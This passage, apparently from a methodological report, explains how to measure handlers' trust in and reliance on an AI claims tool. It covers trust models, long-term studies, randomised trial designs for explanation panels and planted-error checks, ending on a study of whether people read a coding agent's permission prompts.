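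The claims office can learn from cases where the two measures differ. For example, a handler might estimate that the tool is 60% accurate on difficult claims but still follow nearly all of its recommendations on them. That handler already knows the tool makes mistakes, so the office should look at the handler's workload and at how hard the files are to check, rather than issue another reminder.

### A model of how trust changes

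Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, developed a simple mathematical model of how a person's trust changes with each success or failure of a system. They based it on earlier findings that failures usually affect trust more than successes do, and that trust settles down with experience. The model represents trust by a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. Two running totals determine the shape of the curve: α, which grows with successes, and β, which grows with failures. Predicted trust is the average of the curve:

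- Trust = α ÷ (α + β)
- After each success, α increases by a fixed amount, wₛ
- After each failure, β increases by a fixed amount, w_f

Suppose a new handler starts with both totals at 2, so trust is 50%. Each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 3 to β. If the tool is right on 17 of the first 20 claims, α is 2 + 17 = 19 and β is 2 + 9 = 11. Trust is then 19/30, or 63%, although the tool was right 85% of the time.

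More experience would not close this gap. If the tool is right on a constant share r of claims, trust eventually settles at r × wₛ ÷ [r × wₛ + (1 − r) × w_f], which here is 0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.45), or 65%. It would settle at 85% only if failures and successes counted equally. Comparing trust with the tool's accuracy is strictly fair only if the office fits the model to handlers' estimates of that accuracy, because a score of 63% on a general trust scale does not mean that a handler thinks the tool is right 63% of the time.

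The order of the failures affects trust along the way but not at the end:

| Predicted trust after | 3 claims | 10 claims | 17 claims | 20 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three failures come first | 15% | 45% | 59% | 63% |
| The three failures come last | 71% | 86% | 90% | 63% |

Early failures could still do lasting harm in practice, because a handler whose trust has dropped to 15% may stop using the tool before that trust can recover. The model leaves this out because it assumes the person keeps watching the tool succeed and fail.

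Each failure lowers trust less as the handler gains experience. A failure on the very first claim cuts the handler's trust from 50% to 29%, but after 200 claims at the usual accuracy, one more failure lowers it by less than a percentage point. This stability becomes a problem when the tool changes. If an update after claim 200 cut the tool's accuracy to 60%, predicted trust would fall only from 65% to 61% over the next 20 claims, although it would eventually settle at 33%. Guo and Yang assume that a system's reliability stays constant, so they have not shown that real users would adjust this slowly.

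They tested the model on data from 39 people who supervised four simulated drones. The drones' threat detector was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, the model used the other 38 people's data, that person's first ten ratings and one in every ten after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. For most participants, failures did affect trust more than successes.

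The error was 0.059 when the model received every second rating and 0.085 when it received one in 25. An office can therefore track trust reasonably well without asking staff to rate it after every claim, though these trials took about an hour and trust may be less predictable over a year of work. The model did not fit two groups, which Guo and Yang call oscillators, whose trust swung widely, and disbelievers, whose trust stayed low throughout. In an office with a few disbelievers, their low ratings could pull down the average and make all the staff seem mildly distrustful.

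The model also assumes that people learn immediately whether the system succeeded, but claims handlers often do not. At the month 6 rate of over-reliance, a new handler would probably catch only one of the three failures and mistake the other two for successes. Predicted trust would then be 21/26, or 81%, instead of 63%, and it would be 92% if the handler caught none of them. Checking less would therefore raise trust even if the tool stayed the same, and higher trust might lead to less checking.

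### Studies that followed people over time

An experiment on conversations with AI assistants suggests that unseen errors have this effect. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 difficult questions, mostly about physics and probability, each with two possible answers. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. The fifth conversation showed how much the first four had affected participants.

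When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, assistants with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and assistants with a bad record 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two kinds were equally persuasive. Reliance tended to be high from the first conversations and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

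Students in a preliminary test answered only 47% of the questions correctly, so participants had little chance of spotting errors by themselves. Claims handlers can check the file, so they should spot more errors. But when the file doesn't show the right answer, they are in much the same position as the participants without feedback, and may learn little about the tool's accuracy from experience alone.

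Patricia Kahr and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology have studied both newcomers and experienced users. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), participants estimated jail terms for 20 criminal cases with advice from a model of either high or low accuracy. They trusted the accurate model more, and their stated trust in it rose over the 20 cases, while their reliance did not decline. A handler at the claims office would need about two hours for 20 claims in month 1, so the experiment covers only the beginning of a person's use of a system.

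In a later experiment on the timing of errors, *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 people judge 14 legal cases before and after receiving advice that was generally good but included occasional errors. Stated trust fell significantly after both early and late errors, but reliance fell significantly only after early ones. Both recovered, and trust recovered quickly. An owner who tracked only trust scores might therefore overreact to one bad week late in the year, even though users still relied on the tool as before. Errors in the first weeks deserve prompt attention because they can make users rely on the tool less.

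*The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 dissertation that brings this research together, adds a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks. It concludes that trust and reliance are related but change differently over time. Some early experiences anchored people's behaviour, so when the system's performance changed, they relied on it too much or too little for a while. Familiarity made people more tolerant of errors, which the dissertation warns is not always appropriate.

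The longest-term evidence comes from interviews. In *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), Kahr and colleagues interviewed logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years. Inconsistent behaviour and frequent attempts to improve the system had made it harder to understand and control, which disrupted the experts' growing trust in it. The experts also overrode some correct plans to protect their colleagues' well-being, which a decision log would record as under-reliance. Interviews are a good way to uncover such reasons, but they depend on memory, so they cannot show how fast trust grew or how far it fell after an update.

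Repeated surveys avoid the problem of memory but need the same people each time. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute of technology three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Daily use of AI rose from 52.4% in the first survey to 95.7% in the third. Participants also attempted four maths problems, getting 95.2% of answers right on the easiest and 47.8% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, belief that the answer was right exceeded accuracy by 34.6 percentage points.

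That gap is another reason to measure calibration separately for difficult cases. However, only participants who had used ChatGPT on a problem rated whether its solution was correct, so the figures for belief and accuracy may not cover the same people. Participants also joined and left between surveys, and the study had no control group or significance tests, so it cannot show that using AI for six months changed anyone's confidence.

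### How explanations affected trust

Explanations have had no consistent effect on trust in these studies. *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* compared human-like explanations with another type. The human-like explanations made no general difference to trust, but they raised trust in the accurate model. This is a better result than a general rise, because the model's accuracy justified the extra trust. Since the experiment compared two types of explanation, it does not show how trust would have developed without any.

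In Warren and colleagues' experiment, which did include a group without explanations, written rationales had no detectable effect on trust. In a dissertation on how researchers measure trust in AI, Scharowski calls the evidence that explanations increase trust inconclusive. The claims office should therefore not expect the panel to move trust in a particular direction, or treat a rise in trust as proof that the panel works.

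Explanations may be more useful when they adapt to a user's current level of trust. Srinivasan (2025) tested this with lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Participants saw an explanation supporting the AI's advice when their trust was low, and one arguing against it when their trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. An office copying this method would need a current estimate of each user's trust, perhaps from a model like Guo and Yang's.

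### Why more trust is not the goal

The best level of trust depends partly on how much the tool adds to what its user already knows. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analysed this mathematically in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. In their model, a worker and an AI each have a set of clues about the right answer, and some clues are in both sets. The worker multiplies the AI's evidence by a number that represents trust, where 1 means taking the evidence at face value, and adds the result to their own evidence. A worker who overlooks the overlap counts the shared clues twice, a mistake called correlation neglect.

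If all clues are equally informative, their formulas imply that such a worker is most accurate when:

- Trust = worker's clues × share of the AI's clues that are new to the worker ÷ clues that only the worker has

Suppose a handler has 10 clues. If a tool has 6 clues, 3 of which the handler already has, the best level of trust is 10 × 0.5 ÷ 7, or about 0.7. If a tool has 14 clues, 7 of which the handler already has, the best level is 10 × 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7. Half of each tool's clues are new to the handler, but the handler should discount the first tool's evidence and give the second tool's evidence more than face value.

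Distrust can therefore partly compensate for double counting. Kong and colleagues also show that when the overlap is large, a worker who overlooks it can become less accurate with a more capable AI, because there is more evidence to count twice.

They applied the model to existing data on 643 workers who answered multiple-choice questions with one of two older language models, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but workers gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight that an ideal reasoner would have given it. In a simulation, correcting this raised accuracy by about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and by almost nothing with Llama, even though workers behaved much the same with both. A campaign to increase trust would therefore have had little value in the Llama deployment.

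The analysis assumes a simple rule for how people combine evidence, and the data gave only a rough estimate of how well workers allowed for overlap. It still suggests how the claims office should set its target for trust. Across all claims, the tool alone is more accurate than the handlers who use it, so more trust might raise average accuracy. On difficult claims, the tool is right only 65% of the time, and the office does not yet know how accurate handlers would be without it. The office should find out before encouraging handlers to trust the tool more on those claims.

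Trust also affects whether anyone keeps checking the tool. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to model users, who can adopt or reject an AI system, and developers, who can pay extra to make it safe or risk a penalty for making it unsafe. In the model, trust means monitoring the system less often, and monitoring lowers a user's payoff. Over time, both groups move towards the strategies that have had the highest payoffs.

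One type of user in the model always adopts the system and never checks it, and a second never adopts it. A third type checks every time and stops using the system after a bad result. A fourth does the same until it sees a set number of good results in a row, then checks only occasionally. With a threshold of 10 good results and a 10% chance of checking afterwards, this user would make about 19 checks in 100 uses of a safe system. A fifth type instead checks only occasionally after a run of bad results.

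The model tends towards one of three long-run outcomes: developers make unsafe systems that nobody uses, unsafe systems that many people use, or safe systems that many people use. For the safe outcome, penalties must be larger than the extra cost of safety, and checking must be easy enough for users to do at least occasionally. If users trust completely, developers can save money on safety without losing customers.

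This result is theoretical and uses no data from real users, and each developer in the model is either always safe or always unsafe. An update can make a real tool worse after its users have already cut back their checks. If the claims tool's accuracy fell from 85% to 60%, a handler who checked one claim in ten would check about 10 of the next 100 claims and find about four errors instead of the usual one or two. Few handlers would notice such a small difference, but the monthly audit of 1,000 claims would show about 400 wrong recommendations instead of 150.

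## Isolating the effect of the explanation in a live system

By month 6, the claims office knows how accurate its handlers are, how long they take and how much they trust the tool. It doesn't know how much the panel of reasons affects any of these, because every handler has had the panel since launch. To find out, it has to compare decisions made with and without the panel, and the easiest way to do that gives the wrong answer.

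### Why clicks on the explanation mislead

Suppose the panel stayed closed until a handler clicked on it. The log would show which claims handlers decided with the panel open, and the office could compare their accuracy on those claims with their accuracy on the rest. But handlers choose when to click, and they probably click more often on difficult claims. In this example, the panel has no effect on anyone's decisions:

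| Correct decisions in month 6 | Panel opened | Panel left closed |
|---|---|---|
| Routine claims | 69 of 80 (86%) | 618 of 720 (86%) |
| Difficult claims | 84 of 120 (70%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| All claims | 153 of 200 (76.5%) | 674 of 800 (84.3%) |

On each kind of claim, handlers are equally accurate with the panel open or closed. Across all claims, the panel seems to lower accuracy by almost 8 percentage points, but only because handlers open it mostly on claims that they often get wrong. This distortion is called selection bias, and it can also make an explanation look more helpful than it is. If careful handlers open the panel more often than careless ones, their higher accuracy will seem to come from the panel.

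People seem to study advice more closely when they are unsure. In the student dropout experiment in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants spent 26% more time on the AI's suggestion for each doubling of the time they took to make their first choice.

The office could solve the problem in the table by comparing routine claims only with other routine claims and difficult claims only with other difficult ones. In practice, this works only if the records contain everything that affects both the click and the decision, and they don't include a handler's private doubts about a claim.

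Evidence from online platforms suggests that such adjustments often fail. In *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) studied four Twitter features that users could turn off, such as personalised notifications. They had a randomised test of each feature to show its true effect. They then ignored the control group and compared users who kept the feature with users who had turned it off, as an analyst without a randomised test would have to. Even after three kinds of statistical adjustment, the estimates were poor for all four features and pointed in the wrong direction for three. Each comparison involved millions of users, so small samples were not the cause.

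*Close Enough?* (2022) ran a similar check on advertising. Adjustment usually brought the estimates closer to the randomised results, but they remained unreliable even in the best cases.

### The same recommendation, with and without reasons

The office needs to keep the recommendation the same and randomly vary whether the handler sees the reasons. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* with 400 South Korean employees who had workplace pensions. Participants divided a hypothetical pension balance among 11 investment products, saw a portfolio recommended by an AI, and could then revise their choice. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio, with or without a short written rationale.

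The recommended figures were the same with and without the rationale, so any difference between those groups came from the rationale or from chance. Participants' final choices reflected about 37% of the difference between the two recommended portfolios, and the rationale did not detectably change that share. Each participant received advice only once, so the experiment can't show how rationales affect people who read them every day.

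The rest of the screen, including any confidence score, should also stay the same with or without the panel. When the software hides the panel, it should still log the reasons it would have displayed. The office can then check whether the panel has a different effect on claims where all the reasons support the same decision. As before, the office should compare handlers' accuracy, how often they follow right recommendations, and how often they follow wrong ones.

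### Randomising by decision, by user or by team

Chance can decide who sees the panel for each claim, for each handler or for each team:

| Unit | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Every handler works both ways, so differences in handlers' ability cancel out | Each handler's past experience with the panel affects both kinds of decision |
| User | Each group builds up its own experience, with or without the panel | The test needs many users, because some are better at the job than others |
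| Team | Colleagues who talk to each other are in the same group | Most organisations have few teams |

The drawback of randomising by decision is carry-over, the effect of earlier exposure on a later decision. A handler who has read hundreds of panels may have learned which documents to check, and may go on checking them when the panel is hidden. Another may have come to depend on the panel and no longer know where to look. In both cases, decisions without the panel don't show how well handlers would do if they had never had it.

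*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) shows how carry-over can distort a result. It discusses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw defendants' risk scores in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones. In the paper's main model, judges respond more strongly to scores as they see more of them.

Suppose two identical judges see scores that recommend detention for 10 percentage points more defendants than the judges would detain alone. When a judge disagrees with a score, the probability that the judge follows it is 20% plus 40% times the share of their past cases that came with a score. If both judges see scores in half their cases, that probability is 40%, and the measured effect of the scores on detention is 4 points. If one judge always sees scores and the other never does, the probability is 60% for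 the judge who sees them, and the measured effect is 6 points. The 6-point figure is the better estimate of the effect of using scores in every case.

Randomising by case can also overstate the effect of full use. It does so in another of their models, where judges can act on only so many high-risk warnings and respond less as the warnings accumulate. These models describe how judges might behave, and the Dane County trial itself found no statistically significant carry-over. But Raji and Liu point out that the trial tested for carry-over by reordering the cases, which leaves the judge's average exposure at about half. The test could therefore miss any carry-over that depends on average exposure.

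### Four effects of repeated exposure

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that separate what assistance does at first from what it does after long use. They study assistance as a whole, so their comparison group sees no recommendation. Adapting their approach to explanations means showing every handler the recommendation and varying only the explanation panel.

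Suppose the office had started a very large trial at launch, and found these accuracies in month 6:

| Handlers' history with the panel | Accuracy in month 6 |
|---|---|
| Never shown | 80.7% |
| First shown now | 84.7% |
| Always shown | 82.7% |
| Shown until now, then withdrawn | 78.7% |

Each effect is the difference between two of these groups in the same month:

| Effect | Formula | Result |
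|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First shown now − never shown | 84.7 − 80.7 = +4 points |
| Habituation | Always shown − first shown now | 82.7 − 84.7 = −2 points |
| Global | Always shown − never shown | 82.7 − 80.7 = +2 points |
| Skilling | Shown then withdrawn − never shown | 78.7 − 80.7 = −2 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. It measures how much better handlers decide after six months with the panel than they would have without it, which is the office's main question. The skilling effect compares two groups that both work without the panel, so it measures how much skill handlers have gained or lost. In this adaptation, the skill is judging a recommendation without being given reasons for it. A negative skilling effect suggests deskilling, though Wang and Baiocchi consider the evidence for deskilling to be at an early stage.

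A one-week test at launch would have compared handlers new to the panel with handlers who didn't have it. If the immediate effect was the same then as in month 6, the office would have concluded that the panel adds 4 points, twice its real effect after six months. Withdrawing the panel from some handlers for a week in month 6 would give the same wrong estimate (82.7 − 78.7 = 4). That figure correctly predicts how much accuracy would drop at first if the office removed the panel, but half of the drop would come from skills that handlers lost while they had the panel.

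Randomising by decision for six months would not reveal the decline either. Handlers would see the panel on half their claims, so suppose each decline were half as large, or one point. They would be right on 83.7% of claims with the panel and 79.7% without it. The difference would again be 4 points, because the equal declines cancel out.

The signs of the effects also suggest what to do. When the immediate effect is positive and habituation is negative, as here, people may be accepting more bad advice or ignoring more good advice. The office can tell which by checking right and wrong recommendations separately, and Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviews. When the immediate effect is negative and habituation is positive, users need time to learn the tool, so the office should give them realistic practice before using it on real cases.

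Measuring the immediate effect more than once helps separate habituation from other changes. If the panel had added 5 points at launch instead of 4, its effect would have fallen by 3 points by month 6. Habituation would account for 2 of those points. The third would come from something that made the panel less useful even to handlers seeing it for the first time, such as a new mix of claims or the handlers' greater experience of the job.

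### The double wedge design

To measure all four effects, a trial needs users with each of the four histories in every period. Wang and Baiocchi do this by staggering both the starts and the stops of assistance. One group has assistance throughout and another never has it. Of the remaining groups, some gain assistance and others lose it, each at a different time. The design is called a "stepped double wedge" because the starts and stops form two wedges on a chart of users against time.

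The design makes efficient use of its participants. Handlers who will gain the panel in month 5 count as "never shown" until then, and handlers who will lose it in month 5 count as "always shown". The researchers also calculate how many users to put in each group to keep the largest possible error small. For 40 handlers and six monthly periods, their formulas give roughly this allocation:

| Group | Handlers |
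|---|---|
| Never have the panel | 5 |
| Always have the panel | 4 |
| Gain it in month 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 18, or 3 to 4 each month |
| Lose it in month 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 13, or 2 to 3 each month |

With monthly periods, handlers are new to the panel only at the start of the month they gain it. The office should audit extra claims from their first week, or the estimate of the immediate effect will include some habituation.

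The design extends one from *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (Basse, Ding and Toulis, 2019), which staggered only the starts and so could not measure lost skill. One of that paper's motivating examples is a study of American households that received regular reports on their energy use. The households used less energy after the first report, but the effect was much smaller after a few more.

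An office that has already given everyone the panel can't create a "never shown" group from its current staff, but it can withdraw the panel from them at different times and randomise which new recruits get it. A better precaution is to withhold a new feature from a small random group from the start. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Collis) describes such a group at Facebook, which keeps some users out of all its experiments to measure the experiments' cumulative effect.

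### How far randomising by decision goes wrong

Wang and Baiocchi calculate the bias of randomising by decision for three ways in which users might change. Their users decide just as well without assistance as if they had never had it, so the skilling effect is zero. In a long trial that assists half of all decisions, the result then includes only half of the habituation effect, because users have had only half of the exposure. For a tool that is right 85% of the time, a 10-point change in how often users follow its recommendations would have these consequences:

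| Change in users after full exposure | Habituation effect on accuracy | Error in the estimated global effect |
|---|---|---|
| Growing automation bias: they follow all recommendations more often | +7 points | 3.5 points too low |
| Alert fatigue: they follow all recommendations less often | −7 points | 3.5 points too high |
| Gradual calibration: they follow right recommendations more often and wrong ones less often | +10 points | 5 points too low |

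Growing automation bias improves accuracy here because the tool is usually right. In the alert fatigue model, users lose confidence each time they see the tool make a mistake, so the model applies only where users learn of mistakes quickly. In all three models, the bias in the estimated average effect grows as the trial gets longer, because users with full assistance would have more time to change.

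Randomising by decision still gives less noisy results, because each user serves as their own comparison. In simulations of growing automation bias, the double wedge estimated the global effect with a smaller typical error than randomising by decision only in large enough trials. It needed about 175 users when full exposure made them 20 points more likely to follow recommendations, and about 3,700 when it made them 5 points more likely. A trial of 40 people may therefore estimate the global effect more accurately by randomising decisions, despite the bias. But such a trial can't separate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects without strong assumptions about how users change.

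Few trials have looked for these effects. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance published between January 2023 and June 2026. In every trial, some people used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 trials (19%) examined how its effect changed with repeated use or lasted after it was removed. The others may have measured something close to an immediate effect, especially since the median number of decisions per person was only 28. The exact share is uncertain because an AI tool selected the papers and extracted the data, which one researcher then checked and often corrected.

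### Google's method for measuring user learning

Engineers at Google had already faced the same problem with search advertisements. Showing more advertisements raises revenue at first, but users who see many poor ones may learn to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) report in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that running a test for longer did not reveal this learning, because seasons and software updates also changed the difference between the groups, often by more than the learning did. The team found it practically impossible to correct for these other effects with statistical models.

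The Google researchers solved this by treating both groups identically after the test, in what they call a post-period. For example, one group might see more advertisements than the other for three months. Google would then show both groups the same advertisements, and any remaining difference in how often they clicked would come from their different histories.

The claims office could adapt this by giving the panel to half of its handlers for three months. If it then gave everyone the panel for a week, the difference between the halves would be the habituation effect. If it instead took the panel away from everyone, the difference would be the skilling effect.

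A post-period gives no results until the test is over, so Google added a second comparison. Each day it drew a new random group from a large pool of users who normally saw the old version, and for that day showed them the same new version as the long-term group. Comparing the two groups each day showed how users were learning during the test. In ten such tests, users' willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off, at a similar rate in each test. This method needs a very large pool, and a 40-person office would soon run out of handlers who were new to the panel.

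*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the quality of the advertisements people had already seen or clicked determined whether they learned to ignore new ones. Because of these measurements, Google cut the number of advertisements in mobile search by about half over two years, a change that a short test of revenue might have discouraged.

### Counting users, not clicks

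A trial that randomises by user needs enough users, however many decisions each of them makes. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of users in each of two equal groups is:

- Users per group = 15.7 × (V + p(1 − p) ÷ m) ÷ d²

Here d is the difference to detect, p is average accuracy, m is the number of audited decisions per user, and V is the variance in true accuracy across users. If handlers' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, V is 0.05², or 0.0025. With average accuracy of about 82% and 25 audited claims per handler, the expression in brackets is 0.0025 + 0.0060 = 0.0085. The office would then need about 330 handlers in each group to detect the 2-point global effect.

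Even if the office audited every claim, making m very large, it would still need about 100 handlers per group. An analyst who left out V would calculate that 5,900 audited claims per group were enough, and might collect them from 20 handlers. It would then be hard to tell a real difference between the groups from chance differences between the handlers in each.

In the double wedge allocation above, the month 6 comparison of "always shown" and "never shown" involves only nine handlers. Its margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way, too wide to detect an effect of 2 points. The office could run the trial jointly with other offices, or adjust for each handler's accuracy before the trial. It could also randomise by decision, though this mainly measures the short-term effect. Detecting a 4-point difference would then require about 3,000 audited claims in total, or three months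 of audits.

A study can cover many decisions but few users, as happened in a college advising programme at Georgia State University. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) analysed 5,269 meetings between students and advisers who used an algorithm to spot students at risk. Only five advisers held all these meetings, with three working at any one time because of staff turnover. Students in the comparison group had different advisers, so the trial could show whether the programme as a whole helped but could not separate the algorithm's effect from the five advisers' skill.

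### What can break the trial

Updating the model during the trial changes what users are getting used to. Wang and Baiocchi assume the algorithm stays fixed. If the claims office can't postpone an update, it should release the new model to all groups on the same day. Comparisons within a month will then still be fair, but the "always shown" group will have learned its habits on the old model, so the office should report results from before and after the update separately.

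Colleagues who talk to each other can reduce the difference between groups. A handler with the panel may notice that the tool often misreads repair bills and warn a colleague who doesn't have it. Randomising whole teams or offices limits this, but the effective sample size is then closer to the number of teams, so eight teams of five provide much less information than 40 independent handlers.

Staff turnover can bring selection bias back, for example if handlers without the panel find the work harder and leave. The office should keep everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, and report how many people left each group.

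Some people may also be entitled to the explanations that a trial would withhold. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* describes a right to a clear and meaningful explanation for people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system, which the organisation that used the system to decide must provide. If the claims tool counted as high-risk, the office would have to be able to explain a decision to the customer whether or not the handler had seen the panel. This is another reason to save the explanations hidden from handlers. The main EU rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so a long trial could still be running when they take effect.

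If handlers themselves need access to the reasons, the office can randomise the default. Half of the handlers would find the panel open, and the other half would find it closed but could open it with a click. Comparing the two groups as assigned gives the effect of the default, and a simple calculation then gives the effect of the panel itself:

- Effect of seeing the panel = difference in accuracy ÷ difference in the share of claims on which handlers saw it

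If accuracy differs by 1.5 points between the groups, and handlers see the panel on 95% of claims when it starts open and 20% when it starts closed, the effect is 1.5 ÷ 0.75, or 2 points. Milli and colleagues used a similar calculation for their randomised tests, in which some users had turned the feature off. The 2-point estimate covers only the claims on which the default determined whether the handler saw the panel. It also assumes that group assignment affects a decision only through what the handler sees on that claim. Carry-over would break this assumption, because handlers could apply what they had learned from earlier panels.

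### When a full trial is impossible

An organisation that intends to give everyone the explanations can still introduce them one team at a time, in random order. In each month of this staggered rollout, it can then compare the teams that have the explanations with the teams still waiting for them. This assumes that waiting teams don't change their behaviour because they know the explanations are coming, and that they don't learn from other teams what the explanations contain. If managers choose the order instead, and start with the keenest teams, selection bias returns.

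The office should group the results by how long each team has had the explanation panel, because a single average would mix the immediate effect with habituation. Once every team has the panel, there is no comparison group left. A three-month rollout therefore can't measure the global effect after six months.

If everyone gets the panel on the same day, the remaining option is an interrupted time series. The analyst measures accuracy for many months before the change, extends the trend, and compares later results with the extended line. Suppose accuracy at another office was rising by 0.4 points a month and had reached 79.0% when the panel arrived. Six months later, it was 83.4%. A simple before-and-after comparison would put the panel's effect at 4.4 points. But the existing trend would have taken accuracy to 81.4%, so the better estimate is 2 points.

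That estimate assumes the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at about the same time. A new model, a storm or a change in daily quotas could produce a jump of 2 points. So could chance, because a monthly audit of 1,000 claims has a margin of error of more than 2 points. The analyst can test the first assumption by tracking a similar office that did not get the panel. If accuracy there rises above its own trend in the same months, the panel is probably not the cause.

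## Checking attention with planted errors

In month 6, handlers at the claims office follow 70% of the tool's wrong recommendations, and the audit can't show why. Some handlers may accept the recommendation without opening the file. Others may read the file carefully and find nothing that contradicts the tool. Planted errors help separate these cases. Each is a deliberately wrong recommendation on a claim whose file contains evidence of the error, so a handler who follows it has missed something a careful check would have found.

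Planted errors become more useful as a tool improves. If a new model were right 99% of the time, the monthly audit would find about ten wrong recommendations instead of 150, and the over-reliance rate would have a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. The office would have to audit 15,000 claims to find 150 errors. Planting 80 errors would take far less work, and the office would know the correct answers in advance.

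### Why people miss rare errors

People also tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the first experiment on this effect, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

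*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

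In these experiments, people searched for objects in images, which is a different task from judging an insurance claim. If the effect carries over, handlers who almost never see a wrong recommendation will want stronger evidence before they reject one. Users of a more accurate tool would then miss a larger share of its mistakes.

### Threat images at airports

Airports have planted errors in routine work for at least two decades. Officers who screen baggage rarely see a real bomb or gun, so many airports use threat image projection, which adds recorded X-ray images of prohibited items to the scans of passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. An officer who suspects an item presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the officer examines the bag again without the added image. A message also appears when an officer misses a projected item,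 as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*.

Performance on these images predicts performance on real objects. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed almost 1.2 million projections shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Officers whose catch rate on projections was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But officers caught a larger share of the projections than of the real items, so a score of 90% on planted images does not mean an officer would find 90% of weapons.

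The average catch rate on projections also rose over the four years. Officers may have become more skilled or begun to recognise images they had seen before, and the data can't separate the two. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

Some projections also look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 officers rate 600 of them. They judged that 34% looked artificial or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for projections onto loose items in trays, but only 8% for those onto bags. Officers who learn to spot these projections can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

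### How planting errors changes behaviour

Planted targets can make people better at finding real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. When they mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a T, and gave feedback on those, students found more of the other Ts.

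The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In a second experiment, students searched for both Ts and Os. When every planted target was the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. An office whose planted errors are all missing receipts might therefore train its handlers to look for missing receipts, and would then overestimate how well they check for other errors.

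A later experiment left out the feedback for some students. Planted targets still helped, which suggests that they work mainly by making targets seem more common. Students who received feedback found more targets overall, but their advantage was not significantly larger when targets were planted, so the experiment is weak evidence that the feedback itself helped.

Feedback on every case could even do harm. Caruso and colleagues found that rarity increased people's reluctance to report a target more in studies that gave feedback after every case than in studies that gave none. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Giving feedback only on planted errors avoids this problem, because each of those cases contains an error to find.

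People can, however, find more targets without judging better. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested planted targets as an alternative to having two people read every mammogram. Volunteers searched artificial images for simulated tumours, and planting raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. The volunteers found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing improvement in sensitivity (the ability to tell targets from non-targets). Each experiment had only seven pairs of initial readers, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. Handlers who know about the test could raise their catch rate, the share of planted errors they reject, by rejecting more recommendations of every kind. The claims office should therefore track under-reliance as well.

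### A test with 1,053 software testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of whether people read a coding agent's permission prompts, which ask the user to approve a command before the agent runs it. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

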